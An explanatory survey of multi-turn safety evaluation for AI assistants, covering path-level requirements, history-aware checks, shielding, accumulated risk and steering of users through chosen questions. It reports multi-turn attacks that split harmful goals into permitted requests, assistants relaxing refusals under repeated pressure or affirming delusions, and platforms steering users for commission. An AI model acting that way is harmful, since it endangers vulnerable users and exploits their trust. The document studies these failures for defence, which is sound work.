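# Safety of whole conversations: what tests of single responses miss in multi-turn dialogue systems

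## What a test of single responses sees and what it leaves out

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with a person in ordinary language. Most of those in wide use today, including ChatGPT and Claude, run on a large language model, a program that learns to continue text by training on large amounts of it. People use them for help with homework, medical worries, family quarrels and money. Developers test these assistants for safety before release, most commonly by sending the assistant one message and judging whether its reply is acceptable. Real conversations are longer, and a conversation can lead to harm even if every reply in it would pass this test. Researchers study the problem under several names, including multi-turn safety, interaction harms and accumulative risk.

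### The parts of a test

A *turn* is one user message and the assistant's reply to it. The *history* of a reply is everything said in the conversation before it, including the message it answers. The *assistant policy* is the model, its settings and any standing instructions from the developer, which together produce a reply from a history. The policy usually involves chance, so the same history can lead to different replies. The *user* may be a real person or, in many tests, a *simulated user*, which is a language model playing a person. A *judge*, either a person or a model, labels a reply or a whole transcript. The *path*, or trajectory, is the full sequence of turns in one conversation or in several linked conversations with the same user.

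Let $x_t$ be the user's message at turn $t$ and $y_t$ the assistant's reply. The history is $h_t = (x_1, y_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, y_{t-1}, x_t)$, the assistant's policy $\pi$ draws $y_t$ from $\pi(\cdot \mid h_t)$, and a conversation of $T$ turns has the path $\tau = (x_1, y_1, \dots, x_T, y_T)$. The user reads the replies, so $x_{t+1}$ depends on $y_t$. *TRACER* (2026), a paper on simulated users, accordingly treats the path as a random draw whose distribution depends on the user's profile and background, the opening context and the assistant's policy. Any safety figure for paths therefore applies to an assistant paired with some population of users. A single-response test avoids this complication because it ends before the user can respond to the assistant.

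### From prompt set to pass rate

Testers write or collect $N$ messages and send each one to the assistant in a fresh conversation. A judge labels each reply 1 if it meets a written criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The pass rate is the sum of these labels divided by $N$.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a typical test of single responses. Testers sent the model harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages and counted the replies that did not help with the harm. These made up 94.67% of replies from the bare model and 99.53% on the consumer website, where standing instructions guide the model. An assistant that refused everything would score 100%, so the testers also sent sensitive but legitimate requests. The bare model refused none of them, and the website version refused 0.34%.

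*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants flatter users, pass for human or offer themselves as a substitute for friends, which are less obvious failures than giving harmful instructions. It used 969 opening messages, taken or rewritten from a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and attached to each the requirements that a reply might break, for a total of 3,147 checks. Each of 26 models wrote one reply per message, and another model judged the replies. The best performer, Grok-4.7, failed 13.8% of the checks, but it failed at least one check on 32.2% of the messages. The second figure is higher because each message has more than three checks on average. So even with one reply per conversation, the failure rate depends a good deal on whether it is counted per check or per message.

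Tests of single responses are easy to run and repeat. The whole *EUDAIMONIA* comparison needed about 25,000 replies. When four new models came out in September 2026, they could be tested with the same messages as the models tested in May. Huang and colleagues also replaced the judge with a model from another company and found that the ranking hardly changed. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) point out in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that an organisation can reproduce a failure with a clear record and assign it to a team, whereas a gradual shift in a user's confidence may leave nothing comparable to inspect.

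Testing a whole conversation takes more model calls than testing a single response. *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026) uses a loop that sends the user's message, checks the reply, adds the turn to the history, and generates the next user message from that history. It scores the full dialogue at the end. If each user message, reply, check and final score takes one model call, ten turns need about 31 calls, compared with two for a single reply and its judge. Two assistants also face different tests, because their first replies lead to different second user messages.

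Cost and habit have kept single-response tests dominant. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, cite reviews in which most safety evaluations scored individual replies and the few longer tests mostly assumed a malicious user. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) gives much the same description, although the largest developers now publish results of both sorts. Single-response scores are still of some use as a guide to longer conversations. Huang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.73 between models' results on opening messages and on conversations of two to five turns, and *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) reports nearly the same figure for a different set of models and risks. That correlation is fairly strong, but a model can still rank very differently on the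 two lists. One model in the Chinese study ranked sixth on one and first on the other.

Huang and colleagues' design code also requires products to avoid excessive notifications and support users' time limits. The test excludes these requirements because they concern the wider system or long-term use, which a single reply cannot show.

### Five permitted recommendations

Suppose an automated savings adviser must follow one rule set by its developer, that no single recommendation may move more than 20% of the user's savings into one fund. A user with 50,000 dollars in a mix of accounts asks five times over a month what to do next. Each time, the adviser replies "Move 10,000 dollars into Fund A", and the user does so.

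| Turn | Moved by this reply | In Fund A afterwards | Rule: at most 20% per recommendation | Requirement: at most half in one fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | pass | holds |
| 2 | 20% | 40% | pass | holds |
| 3 | 20% | 60% | pass | broken |
| 4 | 20% | 80% | pass | broken |
| 5 | 20% | 100% | pass | broken |

All five replies pass the test, yet together they move the user's entire savings into one fund. A better judge would not help, because the fifth reply is word for word the same as the first. A judge who sees only the reply must give both the same verdict, and so can block the last step only by also blocking the harmless first one. Applying the 20% only to money still outside the fund would reduce the total, but five replies would still move 67% of the savings, and ten would move 89%.

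The last column of the table gives a *path-level property*, a requirement that is true or false of a whole path. Here the requirement can be enforced with a *history-aware check*, which tests one reply but may look at everything before it. At turn 3, the check adds the proposed 20% to the 40% already in the fund and rejects the reply. Looking at each reply on its own is not enough to enforce a limit on a running total, though it is enough for some other path-level properties.

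OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test that depends on history in this way. It uses difficult conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, though the whole conversation can. This improves on testing isolated prompts, but it is not a test of sustained use. Li and colleagues warn against reading it as one, because a sample may contain many turns while the judge labels only the final answer.

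United States law already requires human brokers to consider a series of transactions as a whole. Under eCFR's *Regulation best interest*, a broker needs a reasonable basis to believe that each recommendation suits the customer. A separate clause requires that a series of recommended transactions not be excessive and that it serve the customer "when taken together", even if every transaction passes "when viewed in isolation". The broker has to judge this against the customer's age, other investments, need for cash and tolerance of risk. So the same five transfers might be reckless for one customer but defensible for another who has a large pension elsewhere.

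### Three ways a path can fail

The savings adviser illustrates one kind of path-level failure, in which pieces of help add up to something harmful. Sometimes the user assembles the pieces. Someone might ask an assistant when a certain office closes, which bus runs from there to a certain suburb and how to look up the owner of a house. Each question is ordinary, but together the answers can help a stalker follow an employee home. In the simulated conversations of *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026), three assistants gave markedly more harmful help when the user spread an aim over several turns than when the user stated it outright in one message. The pieces can also be spread across separate conversations, which is why the definition of a path includes linked conversations. Outside testers hired by Anthropic split attacks on software into requests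 that the company's policy permits, and never showed the model the overall objective. Four of their ten such sessions ended in a working attack, though only with help from a second, weaker model.

A conversation can cause harm even when no one intends it. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) describes an eating-disorder support chatbot that went out of service after users reported that it repeatedly recommended weight loss, calorie restriction and frequent weighing. The chatbot followed fixed rules and used no generative model. A judge who knew whom the chatbot served might have failed the first such message, but without that context it would have looked like common dieting advice.

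An assistant's own standards can also slip as the conversation grows. Suppose the savings adviser refuses at turn 3 to recommend borrowing against the user's house in order to invest. The user raises the idea again at turns 7 and 11 with new reasons, and at turn 14 the adviser agrees. A single-response judge would immediately fail the reply at turn 14, but never sees it because the prompt set includes the question only in a fresh conversation, where the adviser refuses. The test needs a better sample of conversation histories. Anthropic's reviewers noticed similar behaviour in Fable 5.1, which "sometimes relaxed a line it had already drawn". On suicide and self-harm, the bare model passed 99.30% of single prompts but behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of longer conversations, with a margin of 14 points either way. Some gap is expected, since one bad reply makes a whole conversation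 fail. But if replies failed independently at the single-prompt rate, a conversation would need about 73 of them before its chance of passing fell to 60%. Slipping standards could explain the rest of the gap, but so could harder messages or a stricter grading rubric, and the two percentages alone are not enough to separate these explanations.

Ibrahim and colleagues call harmful behaviour *compositional* when replies each look benign but are worrying when taken together, and *emergent* when it appears only after several turns.

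The remaining kind of failure is a gradual change in the user's beliefs, habits or choices. Li and colleagues imagine a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the distress, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rule. Over many sessions, the assistant keeps confirming the same story in words increasingly tailored to what the person accepts, and the person finds other interpretations harder to consider. Li and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not claim that it happens in every system. Even a judge with the complete transcript may be unable to tell whether the replies changed the user because, as Ibrahim and colleagues observe, finding manipulative language in a reply does not establish that it influenced the user's decision.

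A change in a user is not necessarily harmful. People seek advice to change their minds or their conduct, and Li and colleagues cite studies in which users of AI companions felt less lonely for a while. An evaluator therefore has to define the bad outcome in advance. "The user stopped comparing funds before moving money" might be an adequate definition, but "the user became more confident" is not.

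### The clinical argument for judging the whole dialogue

Psychiatrists have urged path-level testing. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, published in JMIR Mental Health in April 2026, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues describe clinical and press reports of a minority of chatbot users who drift over days or weeks towards highly questionable convictions, outright delusions or a suicidal crisis. They argue that some users deteriorate without any overtly unsafe text from the chatbot, as their use becomes compulsive, their sleep suffers, they lose human contact and their attention narrows to the chatbot. The published cases they list include a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide after months of conversation and more than 3,000 messages about his mental health.

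Morrin and colleagues criticise safety tests for scoring the end point of a conversation. CounselBench, a benchmark that clinicians helped to build, mostly assesses single counselling replies, and the mental health tests on the platform Weval largely rate the final response. Newer methods often run for five turns, which suits annotators and budgets, but harmful spirals can run to hundreds of exchanges. Morrin and colleagues contrast this with medical training, where examiners watch a trainee's entire interview with an actor rather than marking only the last sentence.

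They make three proposals:

1. Evaluators should treat the whole dialogue as the thing under test.
2. They should report what happens turn by turn, including when the assistant confirms a delusion or enables harm, when it first offers a safety intervention and whether it keeps doing so.
3. They should calibrate short multi-turn tests against longer, clinically realistic conversations, to find out what the short ones miss.

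The second proposal already has working examples. Psychosis-bench runs 12-turn scenarios in which a model judge scores how far each reply confirms a delusion, from 0 if it brings the user back to reality to 2 if it amplifies the belief. In October 2025 OpenAI published a plot of desirable replies against the number of earlier messages. Its August model did worse as conversations lengthened, a decline that an overall average would have hidden. Morrin and colleagues also want evidence from users themselves, such as their certainty, arousal and sleep, because similar words can come from very different states of mind.

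The article is a viewpoint, with no new data on how often the drift occurs and no evidence that scoring whole dialogues would prevent it. It calls for clinical surveillance because the field still relies on anecdotes, without knowing how many users they are drawn from. Au Yeung is also the first author of Psychosis-bench, which the article presents as a step forward. In the best-known cases, some replies were bad enough that any judge would fail them on their own. The chatbot in the California case allegedly ended by giving instructions for suicide, and in another case a chatbot told a man with a history of psychosis that he should want blood. Such cases are strong grounds for testing deep into a conversation, where standards may have slipped, but weaker grounds for the claim that replies can do harm even when each one is acceptable. For now, that claim rests mainly on clinical observation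 and on surveys linking heavy use with poorer mental health. Morrin and colleagues would keep end-point checks, which they consider essential for acute hazards.

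## When acceptable replies add up to an acceptable conversation

The savings adviser in the previous section passed its check at every turn and still moved all of the user's money into one fund. Whether this can happen depends on what information the check uses. A *reply-only check* $q(r)$ depends only on the reply $r$, while a history-aware check $c(h, r)$ may also depend on the history $h$. Each equals 1 if the reply passes and 0 if it fails. Let $P(\tau)$ be a path-level property of the path $\tau$.

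For the adviser, $q(r) = 1$ when the reply moves at most 20% of the savings into one fund, and $P$ is the requirement that one fund never hold more than half.

### Passing every check and failing anyway

The adviser's five identical replies all pass $q$, but the third breaks $P$, so passing $q$ at every turn does not imply $P$. A judge who also reads the user's latest message still cannot distinguish the third turn from the first, because the user asks the same question each time.

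A reply-only check amounts to a list of permitted replies, and it permits every sequence made from that list, with any number of repeats. It can match $P$ exactly only if $P$ has the form "every reply is on the list". "No reply contains another customer's account number" has that form, so a reply-only check is enough to enforce it. A limit on a running total does not have that form, though a shorter list can still keep the total down. For example, a limit of 10% per recommendation guarantees that the fund never passes half in a conversation of at most five turns. But it also forbids a harmless single move of 20%, and the guarantee no longer holds at turn 6.

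A conversation can also fail through omission. Suppose the developer requires that users hear of at least one alternative before they commit money. A user asks the adviser about Fund A's fees, then its past returns, then how to open an account. The adviser answers each question accurately but never mentions an alternative, and the user invests. Each reply is acceptable on its own because it answers the question asked, but the conversation violates the requirement. A reply-only check can enforce the requirement only by requiring an alternative in every reply, including the one about opening an account, whereas a history-aware check can require it once, before the user invests.

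### Prohibitions and deadlines

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, divided the requirements on a single run of a program into two kinds. A *safety property* prohibits something, and a run that breaks it does so at an identifiable point, after which no continuation can undo the violation. "One fund never holds more than half" is a safety property. The adviser breaks it at the third reply, and moving the money back at turn 4 does not change that. A *liveness property* requires that something eventually happen, and every unfinished run can still satisfy it. If the requirement is that the adviser eventually explain the fees, the next reply could still meet it, however long the adviser has delayed. A safety property in this technical sense need not concern harm, so "the adviser never uses the word 'indeed'" is also one.

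Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties, but Alpern and Schneider proved that every requirement combines one of each. Suppose the adviser must ask only about the user's circumstances until it makes a recommendation, which is the safety part, and must eventually make one, which is the liveness part. In general, given any property $P$, let $S$ be the smallest safety property that contains it, and let $L$ contain every run in $P$ and every run outside $S$. The runs in both $S$ and $L$ are exactly those in $P$. $L$ is a liveness property because every unfinished run either has a continuation in $P$ or has only continuations outside $S$.

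An evaluator can point to the reply that broke a prohibition, but can't prove from a finite transcript that the adviser would never have explained the fees. The usual remedy is to set a deadline. "Explains the fees by turn 3" and "mentions an alternative before the user commits" are both safety properties. Prohibitions alone are a weak test, because an adviser who refuses to discuss money satisfies nearly all of them.

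### Bias that no single conversation shows

Suppose Funds A and B charge the same fees and hold the same shares. A user asks which to choose, and the adviser recommends A, which is a reasonable answer. It then recommends A in each of the next 999 conversations. If the developer earns a commission on A, users have reason to object, but they need many conversations to show the bias because an even-handed adviser could have recommended A in any one of them. An adviser that chose by tossing a fair coin would recommend A twenty times in a row only about once in a million attempts.

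*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced the term "hyperproperty" for a requirement on a whole set of runs. One of its examples is a limit on mean response time. Requiring the mean within each run to be under one second is an ordinary property, which each run either has or lacks. Requiring the mean over all runs to be under one second is a hyperproperty, because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how slow the others were.

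Another example is *noninterference*, a rule for computer systems that hold secrets. Commands from users with secret clearance must not affect what other users observe. Judging a run requires comparing it with one in which the secret commands are missing. Similarly, the natural way to test whether a commission affects the adviser's recommendations is to hold the same conversation with and without the commission in its instructions, then compare the results. A check that follows a single live conversation cannot do this because the other conversation never takes place. A weaker live check could count recommendations across users and raise an alert if A's share of the last hundred fell outside the range from 40 to 60.

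A filter that removes some of an assistant's possible runs can break a hyperproperty, although it can never break an ordinary property, because the remaining runs all satisfied that property already. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, but restricting it to the third option makes it reveal the secret every time. Similarly, a filter that blocks half of the replies recommending Fund B, perhaps because the fund's name resembles a banned word, makes an even-handed adviser biased without making any single conversation unacceptable.

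### Working backwards from the last turn

For a requirement on one conversation of limited length, there is a positive result. Treat the conversation as a game in which the user may send any message from some list of possible messages, the assistant replies, and after $T$ turns $P$ is either true or false. Then work backwards, a method known as *backward induction*:

1. At the last turn, mark each history for which at least one reply makes $P$ true.
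2. At the turn before, mark each history for which at least one reply leads to a marked history whatever the user says next.
3. Repeat the second step until turn 1.

In symbols, with $W_t$ for the set of marked histories at turn $t$,

$$W_T = \{h : \text{some } r \text{ makes } P(h, r) \text{ true}\}, \qquad W_t = \{h : \text{some } r \text{ has } (h, r, x) \in W_{t+1} \text{ for every possible } x\}.$$

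Now let the check $c^*(h, r)$ pass a reply only if every possible next message leads to a marked history or, at the last turn, only if the reply makes $P$ true. If the user's opening message is a marked history, at least one reply passes. Before the last turn, any reply that passes leads to another marked history, so the assistant always has a reply that passes. The reply that passes at the last turn makes $P$ true, so passing $c^*$ at every turn implies $P$.

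Game theorists call the marked positions the *winning region*. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) uses this region to build a *shield*, a program that blocks dangerous actions by a machine learning by trial and error. The shield interferes as little as possible, blocking only actions that would leave the region. Outside the region, no strategy can guarantee that the requirement is met, as *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. The conversation may still turn out well, but only if the user happens to cooperate.

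So if any assistant can guarantee $P$, a check on one reply at a time can guarantee it too. The savings adviser failed because its check lacked the running total, not because it judged replies one by one.

The check may have to account for what could happen in later turns as well as the history. Suppose the adviser may recommend any amount up to 20%, and the user sometimes moves up to 10% of the savings into Fund A unprompted between turns. Nobody moves money back out, and the conversation lasts five turns.

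| After reply | Most the user could still add | Largest share in Fund A that keeps the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | 30% | 20% |
| 3 | 20% | 30% |
| 4 | 10% | 40% |
| 5 | 0% | 50% |

A first recommendation of 20% passes $q$, and it would also pass a check on the running total because it leaves the fund far below half. But $c^*$ rejects it because the user could add 10% before each of the four remaining turns and finish at 60%, even if the adviser recommended nothing more. A first recommendation of 10% passes $c^*$.

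In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) urge developers of language models to adopt lookahead from robotics. Software for self-driving cars works out which situations could lead to a collision and restricts the car's actions before it reaches them. Most guardrails for language models assess risk one step at a time, so they may detect a bad outcome only once the system is already committed to it.

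### What the guarantee requires

The developer must write $P$ precisely enough to determine whether a given transcript satisfies it. Formal notations such as temporal logic can help, but "does not foster dependence" is too vague in any notation.

The list of possible user messages must be complete, but it doesn't need probabilities. Knowing which transitions are possible is enough to compute a shield, according to *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025). People can type anything, so in practice the developer has to group histories by the facts that matter for $P$. For the adviser, these might be the turn number, the share in Fund A to the nearest 10%, and whether an alternative has come up, which makes $5 \times 11 \times 2 = 110$ situations. Without grouping, even ten possible messages and ten possible replies per turn would give ten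 billion different five-turn paths. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) notes that the work of solving such a game grows in proportion to the number of situations. Whether the method is usable therefore depends on the grouping. Grouping also introduces errors, because the program that extracts the facts from the transcript will sometimes get them wrong.

The conversation also has to start inside the winning region. If the user in the example could move 20% between turns, they could move 80% over the four opportunities, and even an adviser who recommended nothing could not guarantee $P$. The requirement would then make the adviser responsible for the user's own decisions. A better requirement would limit only the money the user moves on the adviser's recommendation.

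Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, carry out backward induction with probabilities. Their systems are language models that act through software tools, where the danger is an irreversible action such as deleting a database. For each situation $s$ with $k$ steps left, they compute the risk under the worst permitted choices:

$$V_k(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, V_{k-1}(s').$$

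Here $a$ runs over the permitted actions, and $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. The risk is 1 once harm has occurred. Baheri and Wei estimate these chances from logs and allow for error in the estimates. The resulting limit on risk applies to any model behind the filter, so a developer can replace the model without repeating the calculation. In a test on a simulated file system, seven agents, six of them built on language models, caused no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes. This result is compatible with a true rate of unsafe outcomes of up to about 0.3%.

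Some of their assumptions are much less plausible for conversations. A file system responds to "delete" in the same way whichever model issued the command, whereas people respond to wording and tone. The method also assumes that stopping is always possible and safe because it hands control to a human. That may be true of a half-finished file operation, but a person who has just mentioned suicidal thoughts may be worse off if the assistant falls silent and nobody takes over. A filter that always stops meets every limit on risk, but Baheri and Wei call it "safe and useless". The method also requires the chosen facts to capture everything in the history that affects what happens next. If omissions change the chance of an outcome by up to one percentage point per step, the limit on risk can rise by one point per step, or 50 points over 50 steps.

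Ramnauth and colleagues built a similar system and used it for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming conflicts in schools. They say the system gives no absolute guarantee, because the software can only estimate the state of an interaction and because social norms are hard to turn into rules.

### How small risks combine over many turns

Without a guarantee, an evaluator has only failure rates, and a rate per reply does not determine the rate per conversation. If 1,000 conversations of 50 turns each have a 1% failure rate at every turn, 500 of the 50,000 replies are bad.

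| How the bad replies fall | Conversations with at least one | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All in the same conversations | 10 | 1% |
| Independently of one another | about 395 | 39.5% |
| Never two in one conversation | 500 | 50% |

The middle row is $1 - 0.99^{50}$. If $p_t$ is the failure rate at turn $t$, the chance of at least one failure is at least the largest $p_t$ and at most their sum. These limits hold whether or not failures are independent, but here they differ by a factor of 50. Finding where an assistant falls between them requires testing whole conversations.

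*TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training that is unrelated to *TRACER*, assumes that each turn has at least a chance $p$ of failure if no earlier turn has failed. The chance of at least one failure in $T$ turns is then at least $1 - (1 - p)^T$, so the middle row of the table becomes a minimum. The top row doesn't meet this condition, because a conversation there that survives the first turn never fails. The condition may well hold when an attacker keeps trying new approaches, but probably not when someone is asking for recipes.

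*TRACE* makes two further claims about training methods that show a model single prompts, each with a good and a bad answer. The first is that two models can score equally well on this training data even though, in a long attack, one gives an unsafe reply at every turn and the other never does. Li, Li and colleagues prove this with an attack that opens with a message longer than any training prompt, so every history in the attack lies outside the data, where the two models can behave differently. The second is that training can make a model very unlikely to begin the bad answer, but if the model does produce the first word, it may continue just as harmfully as before.

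The argument about unseen histories applies to tests as well as to training. The paper defines an unsafe reply relative to its history, as $c(h, r)$ does, so a test can't show for certain whether replies are safe after histories it never reaches, even if a perfect judge sees the full transcript.

Safety improvements on single prompts often carry over to multi-turn conversations, but not reliably. Li, Li and colleagues trained five models on 400 harmful requests, without any multi-turn examples, and then ran seven kinds of multi-turn attack. On average, 28.98% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 51.88% under the best earlier training method for each model. But on one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, multi-turn attacks succeeded more often on average after five of the seven earlier methods than before any extra training. The new method made these attacks succeed less often on that model, but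 also raised refusals of harmless requests from 5.48% to 17.23%.

*TRACE* also gives conditions under which the benefit must carry over. Let $B$ be the risk that the original model would pose on the histories the trained model meets. The trained model's expected number of unsafe turns is at most

$$\left[1 - \rho\,(1 - e^{2\varepsilon - \Delta})\right] B + L.$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of $B$ that resembles the training data, and $\Delta$ measures how far training reduced the risk on that data. The term $\varepsilon$ allows for imperfect resemblance, and $L$ is any added risk elsewhere. In an invented example, if $\rho$ is 0.8, training cuts the risk tenfold, each of the two comparisons between training data and conversation is off by a factor of 1.5, and $L$ is zero, then the limit is 38% of $B$. Even perfect training on the covered part would leave 20%. The paper does not estimate $\rho$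 or $\varepsilon$ for any real model, so it explains how single-prompt training can help in conversations but does not predict how much.

### A certificate for several turns

Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, try to prove a minimum level of safety against an attacker who adapts each message to the conversation so far. If the assistant stays safe with probability at least $p$ at every turn, from any safe state and against any permitted message, it stays safe for all $k$ turns with probability at least $p^k$. For $p = 0.95$, this minimum is 0.60 after 10 turns, 0.36 after 20 and 0.08 after 50. A developer who wanted a 90% guarantee could allow only two turns. A real assistant may do much better, but no higher minimum holds without further assumptions, because if each turn is independently safe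 with probability $p$, the chance of staying safe for $k$ turns is exactly $p^k$.

The paper also assumes *safety persistence*. It represents each state of the conversation as a point in a mathematical space, part of which is unsafe, and assumes that with probability at least $\beta$, the next state is safe and keeps at least a fixed fraction of the current state's distance from the unsafe part. The probability of staying safe for $k$ turns is then at least $\beta^k$, which Liu and colleagues present as an improvement whenever $\beta$ is larger than $p$. In their example, a simplified formula with $\beta = 0.98$ supports a 90% guarantee for five turns, while the original formula with $p = 0.9$ supports it for one.

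This improvement cannot occur if both numbers are exact, because the chance that the next state is safe and keeps its distance is never greater than the chance that it is safe. The worst-case $\beta$ is therefore at most the worst-case $p$. For Llama 2, the paper estimates $\beta$ at 0.79 and $p$ at 0.78, a difference well within the error of 100 samples per group of conversation states. The full method also certifies those groups separately, which accounts for more of the reported gain.

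Even so, the certified levels are low. The best model tested, GPT-4o, received a guarantee of 0.55 for five turns and 0.32 for ten. It stayed safe in 78% of five-turn trials and 62% of ten-turn trials against scripted attacks that escalated from innocent questions to a harmful request. The formal guarantee does not cover those attacks, because it applies only to an attacker who changes a reference message by at most five characters, not to one who rephrases a request or builds up to it gradually. All six models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

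### Whether a good history-aware check is enough

One could write down $P$, compute $c^*$ by backward induction, and run it on every reply instead of testing whole conversations. The check acts before the harm occurs and can record exactly which reply it blocked. It also covers every requirement on a single conversation that any assistant could guarantee.

The check cannot enforce some important requirements. Some involve comparing conversations, as with the commission. Others concern the user's beliefs or sleep, which the transcript may not reveal, so psychiatrists would like to ask users about them directly. The check also enforces only the rules someone thought to write down. The eating-disorder chatbot in the previous section went out of service because users reported its advice, and a person reading whole transcripts might have noticed the pattern without a rule for it.

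Existing checks are also further from $c^*$ than the phrase "history-aware" suggests. *CompanionSafe* (2026) describes CompanionGuard, a program for AI companions that reads the dialogue so far and labels the latest reply safe or unsafe. Its training examples come from conversations that a judge found unsafe. Each conversation is cut just after the first offending reply to make an unsafe example, and one reply earlier to make a safe one. This trains the program to recognise when harm becomes visible. In the example with the user's own transfers, that happens at the reply that takes the fund past half, whereas $c^*$ would have rejected the first recommendation. If each reply shifts the conversation only slightly, there may be no offending reply to label.

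Any real check will sometimes wrongly pass a reply, and these mistakes accumulate over a conversation. The chance of at least one in 50 turns can be up to 50 times the rate per turn. To keep this chance below 1% without assuming anything about how mistakes cluster, the rate must be below 0.02%, or one reply in 5,000. By a standard rule of thumb, $n$ independent trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about $3/n$. The developer would therefore need 15,000 correct verdicts in a row, each from a separate conversation like those the assistant will have in use. Testing whole conversations can establish the same 1% limit with 300 conversations, provided none fails. At 50 turns each, these also contain 15,000 replies, but the developer runs 300 conversations instead of 15,000, and the result already reflects any clustering.

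## How a series of reasonable questions can narrow a user's choices

The savings adviser caused harm through its recommendations, but an assistant can also affect what a user ends up with by asking questions. It might ask someone looking for a restaurant "Casual or formal?" and then "Meat or fish?" Each answer shrinks the *option set*, the outcomes the user can still reach from that point in the conversation. *Steering* is the influence of the assistant's replies on where the conversation and the user's choices go. In *Controlling the Conversation*, Banchio, Liu and Perlroth (2026) use a mathematical model to work out how far an assistant can steer a user by choosing which questions to ask.

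### Questions as ways of dividing up the options

The model has $n$ items. Item $i$ is worth $v_i$ to the user and $\pi_i$ to the platform that runs the assistant. The platform's payoff might be a commission, but it could also stand for a public aim such as showing people a wider range of sources. The platform knows its own payoffs. At the start, neither the platform nor the user knows what the items are worth to the user, who finds out only through the conversation:

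1. The assistant divides the items still in play into groups and asks the user to choose one.
2. The user learns the average value of each group and picks the group with the highest average. If groups tie, the user picks the one the platform prefers.
3. The assistant divides the chosen group again, and so on until the user picks a group with only one item in it.

Each question is therefore a *partition*, a division of a set into groups that do not overlap and leave nothing out.

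Suppose there are four items, worth A = 10, B = 0, C = 6 and D = 6 to the user.

| First question | Averages the user compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A or B, or C or D? | 5 and 6 | C or D, worth 6 |
| C, or something else? | 6 and 5.33 | C, worth 6 |
| A, or something else? | 10 and 4 | A, worth 10 |
| B, or something else? | 0 and 7.33 | A, worth 10 |

All four questions are reasonable, and the user answers each one sensibly, but the question asked first determines whether the user gets 10 or 6. A platform that earns most from C would start with the second of the four. The last row shows that a poor suggestion can help the user. Turning down B raises the average of the remaining options to 7.33, and after that no sequence of questions leads to C or D.

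### Why the user has no regrets

Banchio and colleagues prove that the user never wishes they had picked a different group earlier. The chosen group has an average at least as high as that of any group the user rejected. When the assistant divides the chosen group, at least one part must have an average at least as high as the whole. So the next question always includes a part whose average is at least as high as that of any rejected group.

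This property is weaker than it sounds. The user who chose "C or D" ends with an item worth 6, and the rejected group averaged 5, so by the paper's definition the user has nothing to regret. But the rejected group contained an item worth 10, which the user never finds out. The property also does not cover whether other questions would have led to a better result. If an evaluator asked this user "Would you answer any of the questions differently?", the user would say no.

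The same reasoning limits how far the platform can steer the user. The average value of the remaining items never falls from one turn to the next, so the final item must be worth at least the average of all the items at the start. In the example that average is 5.5, so no series of questions can make the user end with B. But a single question is enough to steer the user to any item worth at least the starting average. Such an item is also worth at least the average of the others, so a user asked "this, or something else?" will take it.

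This protection weakens as the number of items grows. If the best of $n$ items is worth $M$ and the user ends with another worth $x$, the starting average is at least $(M + x)/n$. Since $x$ can't be below that average, $x$ is at least $M/(n-1)$. The user is therefore guaranteed at least a third of the best value with four items, but only 1% with 101 items.

### Why recommendations are enough

In this model, a *recommendation* is a question that sets one item against all the rest. Ten items can be partitioned in 115,975 ways, but only ten of those partitions are recommendations. A platform that knew the user's values would need only one recommendation, for the reachable item that paid it the most.

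A platform that doesn't know how much a user values each option has to guess what to recommend. Suppose it sells four funds and earns 100 dollars on each of the first three but only 1 dollar on the fourth. One possible user values the fourth fund at 3, the second at 1 and the others at nothing. If the platform recommends the second fund first, the user compares its value of 1 with the average, which is also 1, and accepts because ties go to the platform. If the platform recommends the first fund first, the user turns it down, the average of the rest rises to 1.33, and the user will no longer accept the second. Asking "one of the first two, or one of the last two?" also fails, because the user compares an average of 0.5 with one of 1.5 and chooses the last two. The platform earns its 100 dollars only if it recommends the right fund first, which is why more elaborate questions can't improve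 its worst case.

Banchio and colleagues measure a platform's strategy $p$ by its *competitive ratio*,

$$\gamma(p) = \min_v \frac{\text{expected payoff of } p \text{ when the user's values are } v}{\text{best payoff any questions could achieve for those values}}.$$

For any fixed order of questions, some user can make this ratio very small if the platform's payoffs are unequal enough. The platform does better by choosing its first recommendation at random. If it recommends each of the three profitable funds with probability one third, it expects about 34 dollars from the user in the example, when full knowledge would have earned it 100. In general, the best strategy recommends the $k$ most profitable items with probabilities $p_i$ that satisfy

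$$p_i + (1 - p_i)\frac{\pi_n}{\pi_i} = \gamma,$$

where $\pi_n$ is the payoff from the least profitable item. This makes the platform equally safe against each of the difficult users. The resulting $\gamma$ is always above $1/(n-1)$, and it approaches that figure when all the items but one pay equally well and the last pays almost nothing.

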